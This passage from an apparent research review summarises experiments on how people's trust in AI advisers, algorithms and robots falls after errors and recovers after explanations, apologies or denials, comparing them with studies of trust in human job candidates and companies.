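Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, asked participants about their trust more than once. The 294 participants, South Korean adults who had invested in funds, went through three rounds of advice about imaginary investments, half with a human adviser and half with an AI. Everyone received good advice in the first round. In the second, about two-thirds learned that the fund their adviser had recommended had lost money. The third round followed in the same session, which lasted 15 to 20 minutes.

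The bad tip cut trust sharply. Han and Ko's statistical model put the damage in the second round at about 0.95 points on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with good advice. By the third round, little of it was left:

| Advice | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| One bad tip, followed by an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| One bad tip, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

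Trust returned to its starting level even when nobody explained the loss. It also rose among people whose adviser made no errors, so part of the increase probably came from getting used to the task. Comparing the increases is therefore a fairer test of lasting damage. Trust grew by 0.25 and 0.18 points in the groups that received a bad tip, and by 0.28 in the group that did not. The shortfall is at most a tenth of a point, though Han and Ko describe the recovery as incomplete in their discussion.

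Participants who scored higher on a short financial literacy test lost more trust after the bad tip and regained more afterwards, though the effect was small. If professionals behave the same way, a sharp drop in their trust ratings after a failure does not necessarily mean they are about to abandon the system.

Participants in this experiment did not lose any money. The investment in the scenario was meant to pay for medical school, and a parent who had really lost the tuition might not have stayed for a third round. Participants also could not leave their adviser, so the recovery shows what happens when people keep seeing a system's later work, which the accountant who closed the program in October would not see.

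### Surprise and reputation

Expectancy violations theory predicts that an error reduces trust because it departs from what someone expected. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 218 people in Germany, who judged six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV alongside an algorithm's estimate of the applicant's suitability, from 0 to 100 per cent, and then gave their own. The algorithm was accurate for three applicants in a row and scored the other three, also in a row, 40 per cent too low. Half of the participants saw the accurate estimates first. The algorithm made several similar errors rather than one, but the researchers asked about trust after every applicant.

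On a five-point scale, trust averaged 2.97 after accurate scores and 2.53 after wrong ones. Participants also rated how closely each score matched their expectations. When the researchers controlled for these ratings, the difference in trust fell from 0.44 to −0.01. That would mean a wrong score lowers trust only if it surprises the person who reads it.

The study does not firmly establish that surprise links accuracy to trust, because the researchers controlled how accurate the scores were but not how surprising people found them. Participants reported their surprise and their trust at almost the same moment, so some may have called the algorithm's answer unexpected because they already distrusted it. The researchers had also registered a different model before the study, in which perceived competence linked accuracy to trust, and changed it while writing the paper.

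Surprise explained less of what participants did. Their own estimates differed from the algorithm's by about 27 points when it was wrong and 15 when it was right, and surprise accounted for less than half of the difference between those two figures. Hunsicker and colleagues suspect anchoring, in which people who see a low number tend to give a low number themselves, whether or not they believe the one they saw. Participants could therefore keep relying on the wrong scores even after losing some of their trust in them.

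Some participants also saw a bar chart of the factors behind each score. The charts for the wrong scores were also wrong, and the researchers hoped that participants would notice this by comparing them with the CV. But participants who had a chart stayed closer to the wrong scores than those without one. The charts made them feel that they understood the algorithm better, but did not make its errors more surprising. An explanation that accompanies an error can thus help to conceal it. Explanations given after an error to repair trust are a separate case.

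Expectations can also come from how someone introduces a system. Victoria Gonzalez, Laura Amo and Sanjukta Das Smith of the University at Buffalo studied this in *Building Trust in AI* (2025). More than 300 working adults read scenarios in which they relied on an AI for decisions at work. Each scenario described the AI either as highly competent or in neutral terms, and participants then learned that it had made no errors, minor errors or major ones. The favourable description raised trust and made people more willing to act on the AI's analysis.

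In the University at Buffalo's press release *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), Smith says that users tend to forgive a small mistake, especially if they have heard that the AI is competent. After a major one, he says, "trust plummets, and no amount of positive framing can recover it." Forgiving small mistakes fits expectancy violations theory. But the theory also implies that a major error should reduce trust in a highly praised system more than in others, whereas Smith says only that praise did not help.

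The release gives no figures, so "plummets" could mean a fall of one point or of four. The paper's abstract stresses the benefit of a favourable description and does not mention a collapse in trust. Participants only read about the AI's errors and did not discover them or deal with their consequences. The study is reasonable evidence that major errors cancel the advantage of good publicity, but only weak evidence that they destroy trust.

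### Whether people punish AI more than humans

People sometimes judge an AI's error more harshly than the same error by a human, but not consistently. The idea that they do comes in large part from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their reward to an algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

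Participants had something to gain or lose from that choice, so it is more convincing evidence than a rating. But a choice between two forecasters can exaggerate a loss of confidence, because someone who trusts the algorithm only slightly more than the human will switch after a small drop.

The same three researchers later found a limit to the effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people were willing to use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect as long as they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg's group found the opposite preference. In its work, described in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people were more likely to follow identical advice if it came from an algorithm. The 2025 paper also cites evidence that people believe algorithms perform almost perfectly and quickly lose trust in them after even a minor error. In the experiment by Freel and colleagues,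 however, mild errors did little or no damage to trust.

Han and Ko suggest that the two preferences belong to different stages, with people favouring an algorithm until they see it fail and then turning against it. Their results support only the initial preference. In a separate experiment with 189 people, participants initially trusted the AI adviser more than a human who gave the same advice, with trust scores of 4.79 and 4.44. But in the three-round experiment, the drop in trust after the bad tip did not differ significantly between the AI and the human, although the paper's abstract describes trust in AI as especially sensitive to errors. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, though probably not a large one.

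People can lose trust even over errors that do no harm. In the simulated advising sessions of *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, the human adviser sometimes failed to notice that a student had chosen an invalid course. The adviser or the AI always corrected the mistake, and all 157 participants ended up with a valid schedule. They still had less trust in an adviser who had made this mistake than in one who hadn't, and were less willing to come back. The AI gained no trust by catching the mistake.

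Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared human and AI advisers over several conversations about reasoning questions. Participants trusted the AI 83 per cent of the time and the humans 65 per cent. A record of consistently good advice also raised trust in the AI more than trust in the humans. This could equally mean that a mixed record lowered trust in the AI more, so the study lends some support to Dietvorst and colleagues, even though participants trusted the AI more overall.

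People may judge an algorithm's error more harshly than a human's partly because they are less used to algorithms doing the job. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested in two studies with 1,199 people whether the bias depends on a human usually being the conventional choice. They argue that presenting the algorithm as the conventional choice can offset the bias. If they are right, the bias should shrink as AI becomes ordinary in more jobs, and results from 2015 may overstate its current size.

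People can also be reluctant to follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to an error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The rate of rejection was about 45 per cent in each group. But the researchers did not measure trust before and after, so the participants may never have trusted the AI much.

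### When a drop becomes a collapse

The experiments use different scales, but each difference can be expressed as a share of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top:

| Comparison | Difference in trust | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Freel and colleagues: severe false alarm last or none, military setting | 0.85 on a 1–5 scale | 21% |
| Han and Ko: bad or good tip, second round | 0.95 on a 1–7 scale | 16% |
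| Hunsicker and colleagues: wrong or accurate scores | 0.44 on a 1–5 scale | 11% |
| Freel and colleagues: severe or mild conditions, all timings | 0.24 on a 1–5 scale | 6% |

Even the largest of these drops in trust is about a fifth of the scale. Participants in Hunsicker's study gave the algorithm an average of less than 3 out of 5 when it was accurate, and still gave it 2.53 after it had badly underrated the applicants.

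However, an average can hide a collapse in trust among a minority. Suppose that trust without an error averages 3.6 on a five-point scale. A fall of about 0.85 could mean that everyone trusts the system somewhat less, or that a third of people drop to 1, the lowest rating, while the rest don't change their minds. In the second case, the error would be a threshold event for that third. Researchers could tell these patterns apart by measuring each person's trust before and after the error and reporting how many people's ratings fell by how much. Freel and colleagues took only one rating per person, so their averages fit either pattern.

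Some features of these experiments probably make the drop in trust larger than it would be in ordinary use. Participants have known the system for only a few minutes, so they have little good experience to weigh against a failure. They also usually answer the questions soon after the mistake. Han and Ko told participants that their fund had done badly, whereas real users often have to find errors themselves, and they don't lose trust over errors they miss. When Jones and colleagues gave no feedback on who was right, an assistant that was wrong every time still persuaded people 48 per cent of the time.

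Other features of these experiments probably make the drop smaller. Misclassifying a picture in an online survey puts nobody in danger, and a participant who loses imaginary savings has little reason to be angry. The mistakes are also all competence violations. No participant learned that a developer had known about the fault and hidden it, so these results can't show whether concealment causes the sudden loss of trust that the honesty example predicts.

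A drop in trust would count as a collapse only if people still rated the system near the bottom of the scale, or refused to use it, after it went back to working well. Han and Ko came closest to testing for this, and trust recovered. Behaviour can change even less than trust does. Freel and colleagues cite an older experiment by Parasuraman's group in which participants kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure.

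## Experiments with repeated errors

The accountant stopped using her assistant after several mistakes, none of them decisive. An experiment with one error can't show how such mistakes combine. Trust falls steadily if each failure reduces it by about as much as the last, levels off if later failures reduce it less, and falls at an increasing rate if they reduce it more. In most of the experiments, trust ratings level off after the first failure or two, but people's willingness to keep using the system can fall faster. Much of this research uses robots, whose mistakes are easy to see.

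### Three failures in six puzzles

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. A tangram is a silhouette made from seven flat pieces. The robot placed four of them and the participant placed three. The researchers programmed the robot to fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles and work properly in the others. When it failed, it froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it had picked something up.

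Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each kind of failure once. The researchers also varied how much the robot appeared to know about its mistake. In one puzzle it gave no sign of noticing. In another it said something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to make any fixes. In a third it named the fault, apologised and made any fixes itself.

Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the faultless first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. This was a fall of 16 per cent of the scale, the same as the fall in trust among Han and Ko's investors after a bad tip. Trust changed little after that. After the second failure, it rose slightly among people who saw the same fault again and fell slightly among those who saw a new one. After the third, it fell slightly in both groups, but the difference between the second and third failures was not significant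 (p = 0.72).

The paper argues that varied failures do more damage than identical ones because a robot that fails in several ways seems generally unreliable. The trust results don't support this, since the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.36). People who saw varied failures did rate the robot as less intelligent after the second failure, but the difference was barely significant and was gone by the third. With only 18 people in the identical-failure group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust.

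The severity of a failure mattered much more. Participants ranked the misplaced piece and the failed grasp as worse than the freeze. The severity of the latest failure predicted trust (χ² = 53.3), and so did the severity of the one before it, though the evidence for this was weaker (χ² = 5.9). These statistics measure the strength of the evidence, and the paper gives no standardised measure of effect size.

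Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude that a severe failure reduces trust most when it follows a mild one, as expectancy violations theory would predict. But that conclusion requires the effect of a severe failure to depend on what came before it, and their test for this was not significant (p = 0.19). The freeze also differed from the other failures in both severity and recovery, since it ended by itself and nobody had to fix anything.

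After a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the problem, and a vague admission worked almost as well as a full explanation with a repair. Acknowledging a freeze made no reliable difference to trust. One participant said of the silent robot, "I didn't know what I should do next." When the robot stayed silent, participants had to notice the fault, work out whose it was and decide whether to step in, which may explain why they lost so much trust.

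### Two failures and two apologies

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured trust in a construction robot between failures as well as after them. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task the robot first succeeded and then failed, after which it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

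Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 after they had read a description of the robot but before they had worked with it, and then changed as follows:

| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The two failures lowered trust by almost the same amount, 19.5 and 20.1 points. Trust recovered 44 per cent of the first loss after the apology and 38 per cent of the second, and it finished about four points below its starting level. The failures mainly damaged beliefs about the robot's competence. Agreement that the robot met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41 after the failed delivery, while ratings of its warmth fell much less.

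Participants' willingness to use the robot again fell more steeply than their trust in it. After one failure, 90 per cent would have given it another chance at a similar task, but only 63 per cent would after two. Average trust was only about four points lower after the second failure than after the first. Gao and Lee's threshold model would predict this if many participants were already close to giving up. The number of errors may also have influenced some participants, since those who refused often mentioned "two errors in two simple tasks".

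The comparison between the two failures is less certain than the table suggests. The paper plots fetching first and counting second, but also reports randomising the order of the tasks. If so, each column mixes first and second failures, and part of the gap between the columns reflects the tasks themselves. Participants did prefer the robot for deliveries, by 77 per cent to 23. The robot also apologised after every failure, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without an apology. In Han and Ko's experiment, trust returned even when nobody explained the loss.

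### Whether the first failure costs most

Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Broken Promise?*, ran an online study of a robot whose words and body language repeatedly contradicted each other. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues, trust fell most sharply after the first failure. *Broken Trust* (2024) replaced the robot with a human actor and similarly found that trust fell significantly after the first contradiction but not after it was repeated.

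*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) seems to suggest the opposite. People worked with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. According to the World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023), 240 people took part, and none of these responses had fully repaired trust after three mistakes. Trust can recover more easily after one mistake. In Guo's master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (2026), trust returned to its initial level after a robot made a single error in a building task, then apologised, explained itself and promised to improve.

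The title of the three-strikes paper overstates its result, because people who trust a robot less than they did at the start have not necessarily given up on it. The result is also compatible with Nesset and colleagues' finding, since trust could fall mostly at the first mistake and then stay low.

Part of the remaining disagreement may come from when researchers measure trust. If Naderi and colleagues had measured it only at the start and after each failure, they would have recorded 65.3, 57.0 and 54.1. The first failure would have appeared to lower trust by 8.3 points and the second by only 2.9. They found two equal drops because they also measured trust after the success in between, when it had climbed back to 74.2.

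The tangram experiment has the same gap in its measurements. Participants rated the robot after the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, all of which contained a failure, but not after the third or fifth. Their ratings were nearly flat, but their opinion of the robot could have recovered between ratings and fallen again with each new failure. A first failure may therefore lower people's general opinion of a system more than later ones do, even though each later failure still causes a sharp temporary drop.

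The response to a first failure can also make a second one more damaging to trust. Nesset and colleagues found that trust fell significantly further when a robot broke a promise than when it had only offered a general apology.

### When trust rises despite errors

Over longer periods, trust can grow even if a system gets no better. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe a study in which Alzahrani's group had people meet a NAO, a small humanoid robot, over several sessions. The robot's error rate stayed constant, but participants reported trusting it more over time, and their smiles and steadier voices suggested the same. Kahr's group followed logistics professionals who used an AI planning system. The system kept making imperfect suggestions, but the professionals trusted it more as they learned to anticipate these and make small adjustments. Benford's group found that professional dancers came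 to trust an unpredictable robot once they could recognise its patterns of movement.

These results fit Lee and See's account of chronic faults. Suppose a planner discovers that her scheduling software always allows too little time for loading lorries, so she adds half an hour and accepts the rest of the schedule. She relies on the system for less than she did at first, but her remaining trust in it is firmer. The next short loading time should do little damage to that trust because she expects it.

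This kind of learning requires errors that follow a pattern and that users can easily notice and correct. The accountant's assistant made a different kind of mistake each time, so she had to check everything. An AI model whose errors vary with small changes in wording would be similarly hard to learn. Some of the growth in trust may also come from familiarity alone, as it probably did in Han and Ko's experiment.

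### Fitting a curve to a hundred ratings

Three failures are too few to show the shape of a curve. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) used data from 39 people who worked through 100 short trials with simulated drones. The drones warned of possible threats and were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. After every trial, participants learned how the drones had done and reported their trust, which the researchers expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

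Their model extends the Beta calculation from the theory section by letting a success and a failure have different weights:

predicted trust = (*a* + *w*ₛ × successes) / (*a* + *w*ₛ × successes + *b* + *w*𝒻 × failures)

The starting values *a* and *b* represent what a person believed beforehand, and *w*ₛ and *w*𝒻 are the weights of a success and a failure. The researchers fit the curve by choosing the four values that make a person's actual ratings most probable. To predict a new person's trust, they start from the values typical of earlier participants and adjust them each time the new person reports a rating.

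As in the simpler calculation, each event counts for less as experience accumulates. The typical prediction error of Guo and Yang's model was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models that update trust by a linear rule. Guo and Yang think their model did better partly because it lets trust stabilise. Most participants' ratings moved around at first and then settled, which is good evidence that trust levels off within a single session.

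In general, the fitted weight for failures was larger than the weight for successes. A later experiment shows that this can be misleading as a description of the typical person. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, gave 130 people a worse threat detector, which was right only 62 to 70 per cent of the time. They sorted participants into three groups by how much they trusted the detector on average and how well the model fitted their ratings:

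| Group | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers, whose ratings follow the model | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers, whose trust is always low | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators, whose trust swings widely | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

Across all participants, a failure weighs about 1.6 times as much as a success, which is consistent with Slovic's asymmetry principle. But this imbalance comes from the 25 disbelievers, for whom a failure weighs 15 times as much as a success. In the largest group, 70 per cent of the sample, a success weighs slightly more than a failure.

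Even the disbelievers may not have lost much trust. Their average starting values, 71.8 and 335.2, imply trust of only 0.18 before the first trial. The equation may weight failures heavily for this group only because that keeps their trust curve low while the detector gets most trials right. If so, their trust was low at the start and stayed low. They also checked the detector's work in 78 per cent of trials, compared with 51 per cent for the largest group.

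In the largest group, each trial changes trust very little. With that group's average values, the first failure lowers trust by about 0.003, and a failure after 100 trials lowers it by about 0.002. If the detector is right 66 times in 100, the gains from successes outweigh these losses, and trust rises from 0.64 to 0.66. A system that is wrong a third of the time can evidently keep the trust it starts with, at least when errors only lose people points in a simulation and they didn't expect it to do much better.

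The model cannot describe someone who barely reacts to four errors and then stops trusting the detector at the fifth, because it gives each new failure less influence than an equally weighted earlier one. Such a person would appear only as a poor fit. The model fitted 14 of the 130 people badly, with a typical error of 0.243 compared with 0.057 in the largest group, but their trust swung up as well as down. All 100 trials also took only about half an hour, and the detector's reliability did not change during that time.

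### Forgiving once but not twice

The best evidence that damage accelerates comes from research on trust between people at work. In *Why don't I trust you now?*, Elangovan, Auer-Rizzi and Szabo (2007) gave 120 middle and senior managers scenarios in which someone broke their trust. They examined how often the person had done so before and whether they seemed unable or unwilling to meet expectations. Managers tolerated at most two violations before their trust eroded significantly. The paper's advice to managers is stricter. It says that people may forgive a mistake once, but that repeating it severely damages trust. It is therefore unclear whether trust falls sharply after the second violation or the third, but both versions describe a limit to what people tolerate.

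This conflicts with the levelling off in the robot experiments. The difference may be explained by the finding that trust eroded more when managers thought the person was unwilling to meet their expectations than when they thought the person was unable to. One missed deadline may be bad luck, but a colleague who misses a third after two complaints seems not to care. Repetition can thus make what looked like a competence violation look like an integrity violation. People are unlikely to think a robot misplaced a triangle out of indifference, but customers could well suspect indifference in a developer that leaves a known fault in place through three updates. The second concealment also did more damage than the first in the theory section's honesty example.

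The managers were responding to a scenario about a colleague, so their answers are only indirect evidence about AI, and they may be less patient with a hypothetical colleague than with a real one. Still, their answers are compatible with the robot experiments. When people attribute errors to limited ability and the system works well in between, the damage to trust mostly levels off, although some of it remains and people may stop using the system anyway. The damage is more likely to accelerate when a repeated failure suggests that someone chose not to prevent it, or when it breaks a promise made after the previous failure.

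## Experiments on dishonesty, apologies and explanations

In the experiments described so far, the classifiers, advisers and robots made unintentional mistakes. Other researchers have told participants that a person or company cheated, or that a machine took a risk on purpose, and then varied what the accused said about it. An apology tends to work well after an honest mistake and poorly after a dishonest act. After a dishonest act, a denial often works better than an apology until someone proves it false. Most of this evidence concerns job candidates and companies, and only part of it carries over to machines.

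### What an accusation does on its own

Kim and colleagues asked students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which a recruiter told the candidate that, according to her references, she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. In one version the references blamed her poor knowledge of the tax code, and in the other they said she had done it intentionally. The faulty return was the same in both versions, and the recruiter's only evidence was hearsay.

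In a pilot study, 71 students rated the candidate just before and after the accusation, on scales from 1 to 7. Their willingness to hire her fell from 5.28 to 3.26 when the accusation concerned her knowledge, and from 4.84 to 2.00 when it concerned her honesty. The drop for honesty is 47 per cent of the scale, more than twice the largest drop in the single-error experiments. But hiring is a stricter test than a trust rating, because a manager can look for someone else.

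The pilot doesn't establish that a charge of dishonesty reduces trust more. Kim and colleagues also measured willingness to risk, the measure closest to trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, with statements such as "I would keep an eye on Ballou". It fell by 1.48 points after either accusation. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found a different pattern among 36 students who watched similar interviews. Willingness to hire fell by about a point and a half after both accusations, while willingness to risk fell by 1.40 points when the charge was dishonesty and 0.83 when it was ignorance. Both pilots show that an unproven accusation against a near-stranger does sudden damage, but they are too small and their results differ too much to show how much more damage a charge of dishonesty does.

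### Apology, denial and proof

In the first main experiment by Kim and colleagues, with 200 students, the candidate answered the accusation. She either took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied everything and blamed office politics at her old firm. In the second experiment, 444 students saw the same videos and then read that the state accountancy board had investigated and found her guilty or innocent. The average ratings of her integrity, and of students' willingness to hire her, were:

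| Accusation and reply | Integrity, no ruling | Hiring, no ruling | Integrity, guilty | Hiring, guilty | Integrity, innocent | Hiring, innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor knowledge, apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 | 5.34 | 5.20 |
| Poor knowledge, denial | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 | 5.07 | 5.31 |
| Cheating, apology | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 | 3.39 | 4.38 |
| Cheating, denial | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 | 5.30 | 5.67 |

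When there was no ruling on the charge, apologising worked better than denying for poor knowledge, and denying worked better for cheating. Kim and colleagues explain this with Reeder and Brewer's schemas. They argue that an apology both admits guilt and signals an intention to improve, and that people give more weight to the intention after a failure of ability and to the admission after a dishonest act. The pattern was clearest for perceived integrity and weaker for hiring, and it appeared in willingness to risk only in the second experiment.

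After a guilty verdict, a candidate who had falsely denied an honest error was rated about as low on integrity as one who had confessed to deliberate cheating (2.62 and 2.63). The denial caused the low rating, because students gave the candidate who apologised for the same error 4.60 after the same ruling. They did so even though the board's ruling used the word "malfeasance" in every case, which could have made an honest error look like fraud.

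When the candidate really had cheated, falsely denying it made almost no difference to her perceived integrity, presumably because it was already low. But participants were less willing to hire her if she denied cheating (2.82) than if she confessed (4.07). Kim and colleagues still worry that the penalty for lying is too small, since most of their other measures barely changed.

An unnecessary apology can also do harm. When the board cleared a candidate accused of cheating, students rated her integrity at 3.39 if she had apologised and 5.30 if she had denied it. When the accusation was poor knowledge, an unnecessary apology barely lowered her rating.

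Neither reply repaired trust completely. Ratings in the first experiment were generally higher than the pilot's ratings just after the accusation, but lower than its ratings before the accusation. Still, a few sentences from the candidate were associated with much higher ratings, even when the accusation was cheating. A sudden loss of trust over an alleged breach of integrity therefore does not always last, at least while the facts are in doubt.

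### Declining to comment

Companies under investigation often say nothing. Ferrin and colleagues tested this response with 102 business students by adding a third reply to the interview, in which the candidate would not say whether the accusation was true because the details were confidential. In a second experiment, 241 students in Singapore saw television reports about the head of a struggling company. He asked employees to take a pay cut averaging 10 per cent and promised to give up shares worth about the same percentage of his own pay. A month later, a newspaper reported that he had received the shares anyway, because his contract did not let the company take them back. In one version he had known this when he made the promise, and in the other he had not.

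| Perceived integrity (1–7) | Apology | Denial | No comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate, poor knowledge | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Candidate, cheating | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Chief executive, did not know | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| Chief executive, knew | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

After an honest mistake, silence did about as badly as a denial or worse, and the chief executive scored 1.10 points lower when he stayed silent than when he apologized. After a dishonest act, silence ranked between an apology and a denial. The candidate accused of cheating was an exception to Ferrin and colleagues' prediction that silence would never do better than the worse of the other two replies. In the second experiment, participants were no less willing to take a risk on the chief executive who had known about his contract when he stayed silent than when he denied the story.

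Their explanation draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who found that people tend to believe a claim as they take it in and reject it only afterwards, if they have the time and a reason. A refusal to comment gives them no reason to reject it. Participants in Singapore rated the refusal as fairly legitimate (a median of 4.33 out of 7) but still held it against the chief executive. Lawyers who advise a company to say nothing may therefore be protecting its legal case while damaging its customers' trust.

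### When the accused is a company

In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) had 282 students in Sweden read newspaper articles about a fictional energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials. For half of the students, the evidence was weak because the investigation was ongoing and the officials denied taking money. The other half read that a hidden camera had filmed an official accepting a bribe. The company then either admitted the bribery and apologised, or called the accusations groundless.

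With weak evidence, students rated the company's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. The researchers expected apology to score higher with the camera footage, but denial still scored higher, at 3.16 against 2.43. On students' willingness to take a risk on the company, the footage reduced denial's advantage from 0.72 points to a statistically insignificant 0.15.

The footage evidently left room for doubt, since students rated the strength of the evidence at only 4.84 out of 7. They could still believe the denial, whereas the apology confirmed that the company was at fault. The students also answered right after reading and never learned who was telling the truth. The result shows what a denial can achieve in the first days of a scandal, and Fuoli and colleagues say it is not evidence of long-term effects.

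Brühl, Basel and Kury (2018), in *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, are more favourable to apologies. Their experiment with 368 people compared an apology with an excuse and a refusal, again after an ethical failure by an organisation. People found the apology more credible than the other replies, which helped repair trust, but it also made the organisation seem more responsible, which hindered the repair.

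These two effects may account for much of the disagreement. How much harm an apology does depends on what people already believe. While guilt is uncertain, a confession adds a lot of blame. Once a court or regulator has established the facts, it adds little, and a company that keeps denying them loses credibility. Before the accountancy board's ruling, the candidate accused of cheating was more employable if she denied it, but after the ruling she was more employable if she had confessed. That case involved one person in a job interview, so applying the explanation to companies is an inference. The closest test is an experiment by Bradford and Garrett, described by Fuoli and colleagues. When participants saw irrefutable evidence against a company, a denial damaged its image, and an excuse damaged it even more. That experiment concerned an unsafe product, not bribery.

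Advisers on corporate crises generally recommend apologising. Fuoli and colleagues point out that most of the experiments behind this advice used accidents such as plane crashes and faulty products, which people tend to see as failures of competence. Apologising may work in those cases but not reliably win back trust after fraud.

### Error and choice in machines

A robot gains nothing from stealing or lying, so researchers need another way to make its conduct look like more than a malfunction. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) used a trade-off between safety and speed. Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, went on simulated military scouting missions behind a partner who was supposed to detect explosives. Half followed a human soldier and half followed a four-legged robot, both computer game characters. On each mission, an explosive went off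 a few metres ahead, startling the participant but doing no harm.

The partner then explained what had happened. On one mission it said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other it said that it had chosen the quickest route, knowing the danger, because they were losing time. Every participant heard both explanations, in varying order, and rated the partner from 1 to 5 at three points:

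| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: good will | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: good will | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion mainly damaged participants' belief in the partner's ability. When they were told that the explosion was an error, their belief in the partner's good will and integrity returned almost to where it had started. When they were told that it was a choice, their belief in its integrity stayed low and their belief in its good will fell by another half point. The explosion was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the explanation. But every participant got an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much trust would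 have returned without one.

Participants judged the robot and the human in nearly the same way. The experiment had 22 people in each group and two game characters that could only give instructions, so it could detect only a large difference. Participants also liked the partner less if it had made a choice, but were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

Many failures of real AI systems resemble the choice more than the weak sensor. Suppose a bank sets its fraud filter to block more payments, knowing this will block some honest customers' payments too. When one of them can't pay for a hotel room, "the system made an error" is a misleading explanation, because someone decided such cases were acceptable. Customers who learn about the trade-off may lose trust in the bank as well as the filter.

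Kim and colleagues found that, between people, denials worked better after breaches of integrity and apologies worked better after failures of ability. This pattern has less support with robots. Kox and colleagues review a few experiments in which robots appeared selfish or broke a commitment. Some found the same pattern, and others found the opposite.

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested whether people forgive a robot differently if they believe it has a mind. They asked 400 people how far they thought a warehouse robot could form intentions and how far it could feel. The participants then checked ten boxes that the robot picked. In most groups it picked the wrong box three times, and each time it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. Believing that the robot had intentions made no detectable difference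 to how well any of these responses worked.

Apologies repaired trust better among people who believed more strongly that the robot could feel. For each extra point of this belief, the change in trust after a mistake was 0.44 points more favourable if the robot apologised and 0.15 points more favourable if it said nothing. The figure was 0.32 for denials, which was not reliably different from silence, and about zero for promises. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who credit robots with feelings may be more receptive to apologies in general. A designer could try to exploit the finding by making a robot seem sorry, but Esterwood and Robert acknowledge that this could be deceptive and could restore undeserved trust.

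### Explanations from AI doctors and firefighting robots

Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting a medical chatbot about fish oil supplements and receiving advice that conflicted with what they already knew. Trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 on a seven-point scale, a drop of 36 per cent of the scale's range. After the chatbot tried to make amends, trust rose to 3.88, recovering about a third of the loss.

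The chatbot blamed the mistake either on inaccurate information it had retrieved or on the user for giving too little detail. It also offered either words of comfort or detailed dosage advice with links. Some participants saw a human-like doctor on the screen, and others saw an ordinary chat window. In the ordinary window, trust was higher when the chatbot blamed itself (3.96) than when it blamed the user (3.49). With the human-like doctor, trust differed little between the two explanations.

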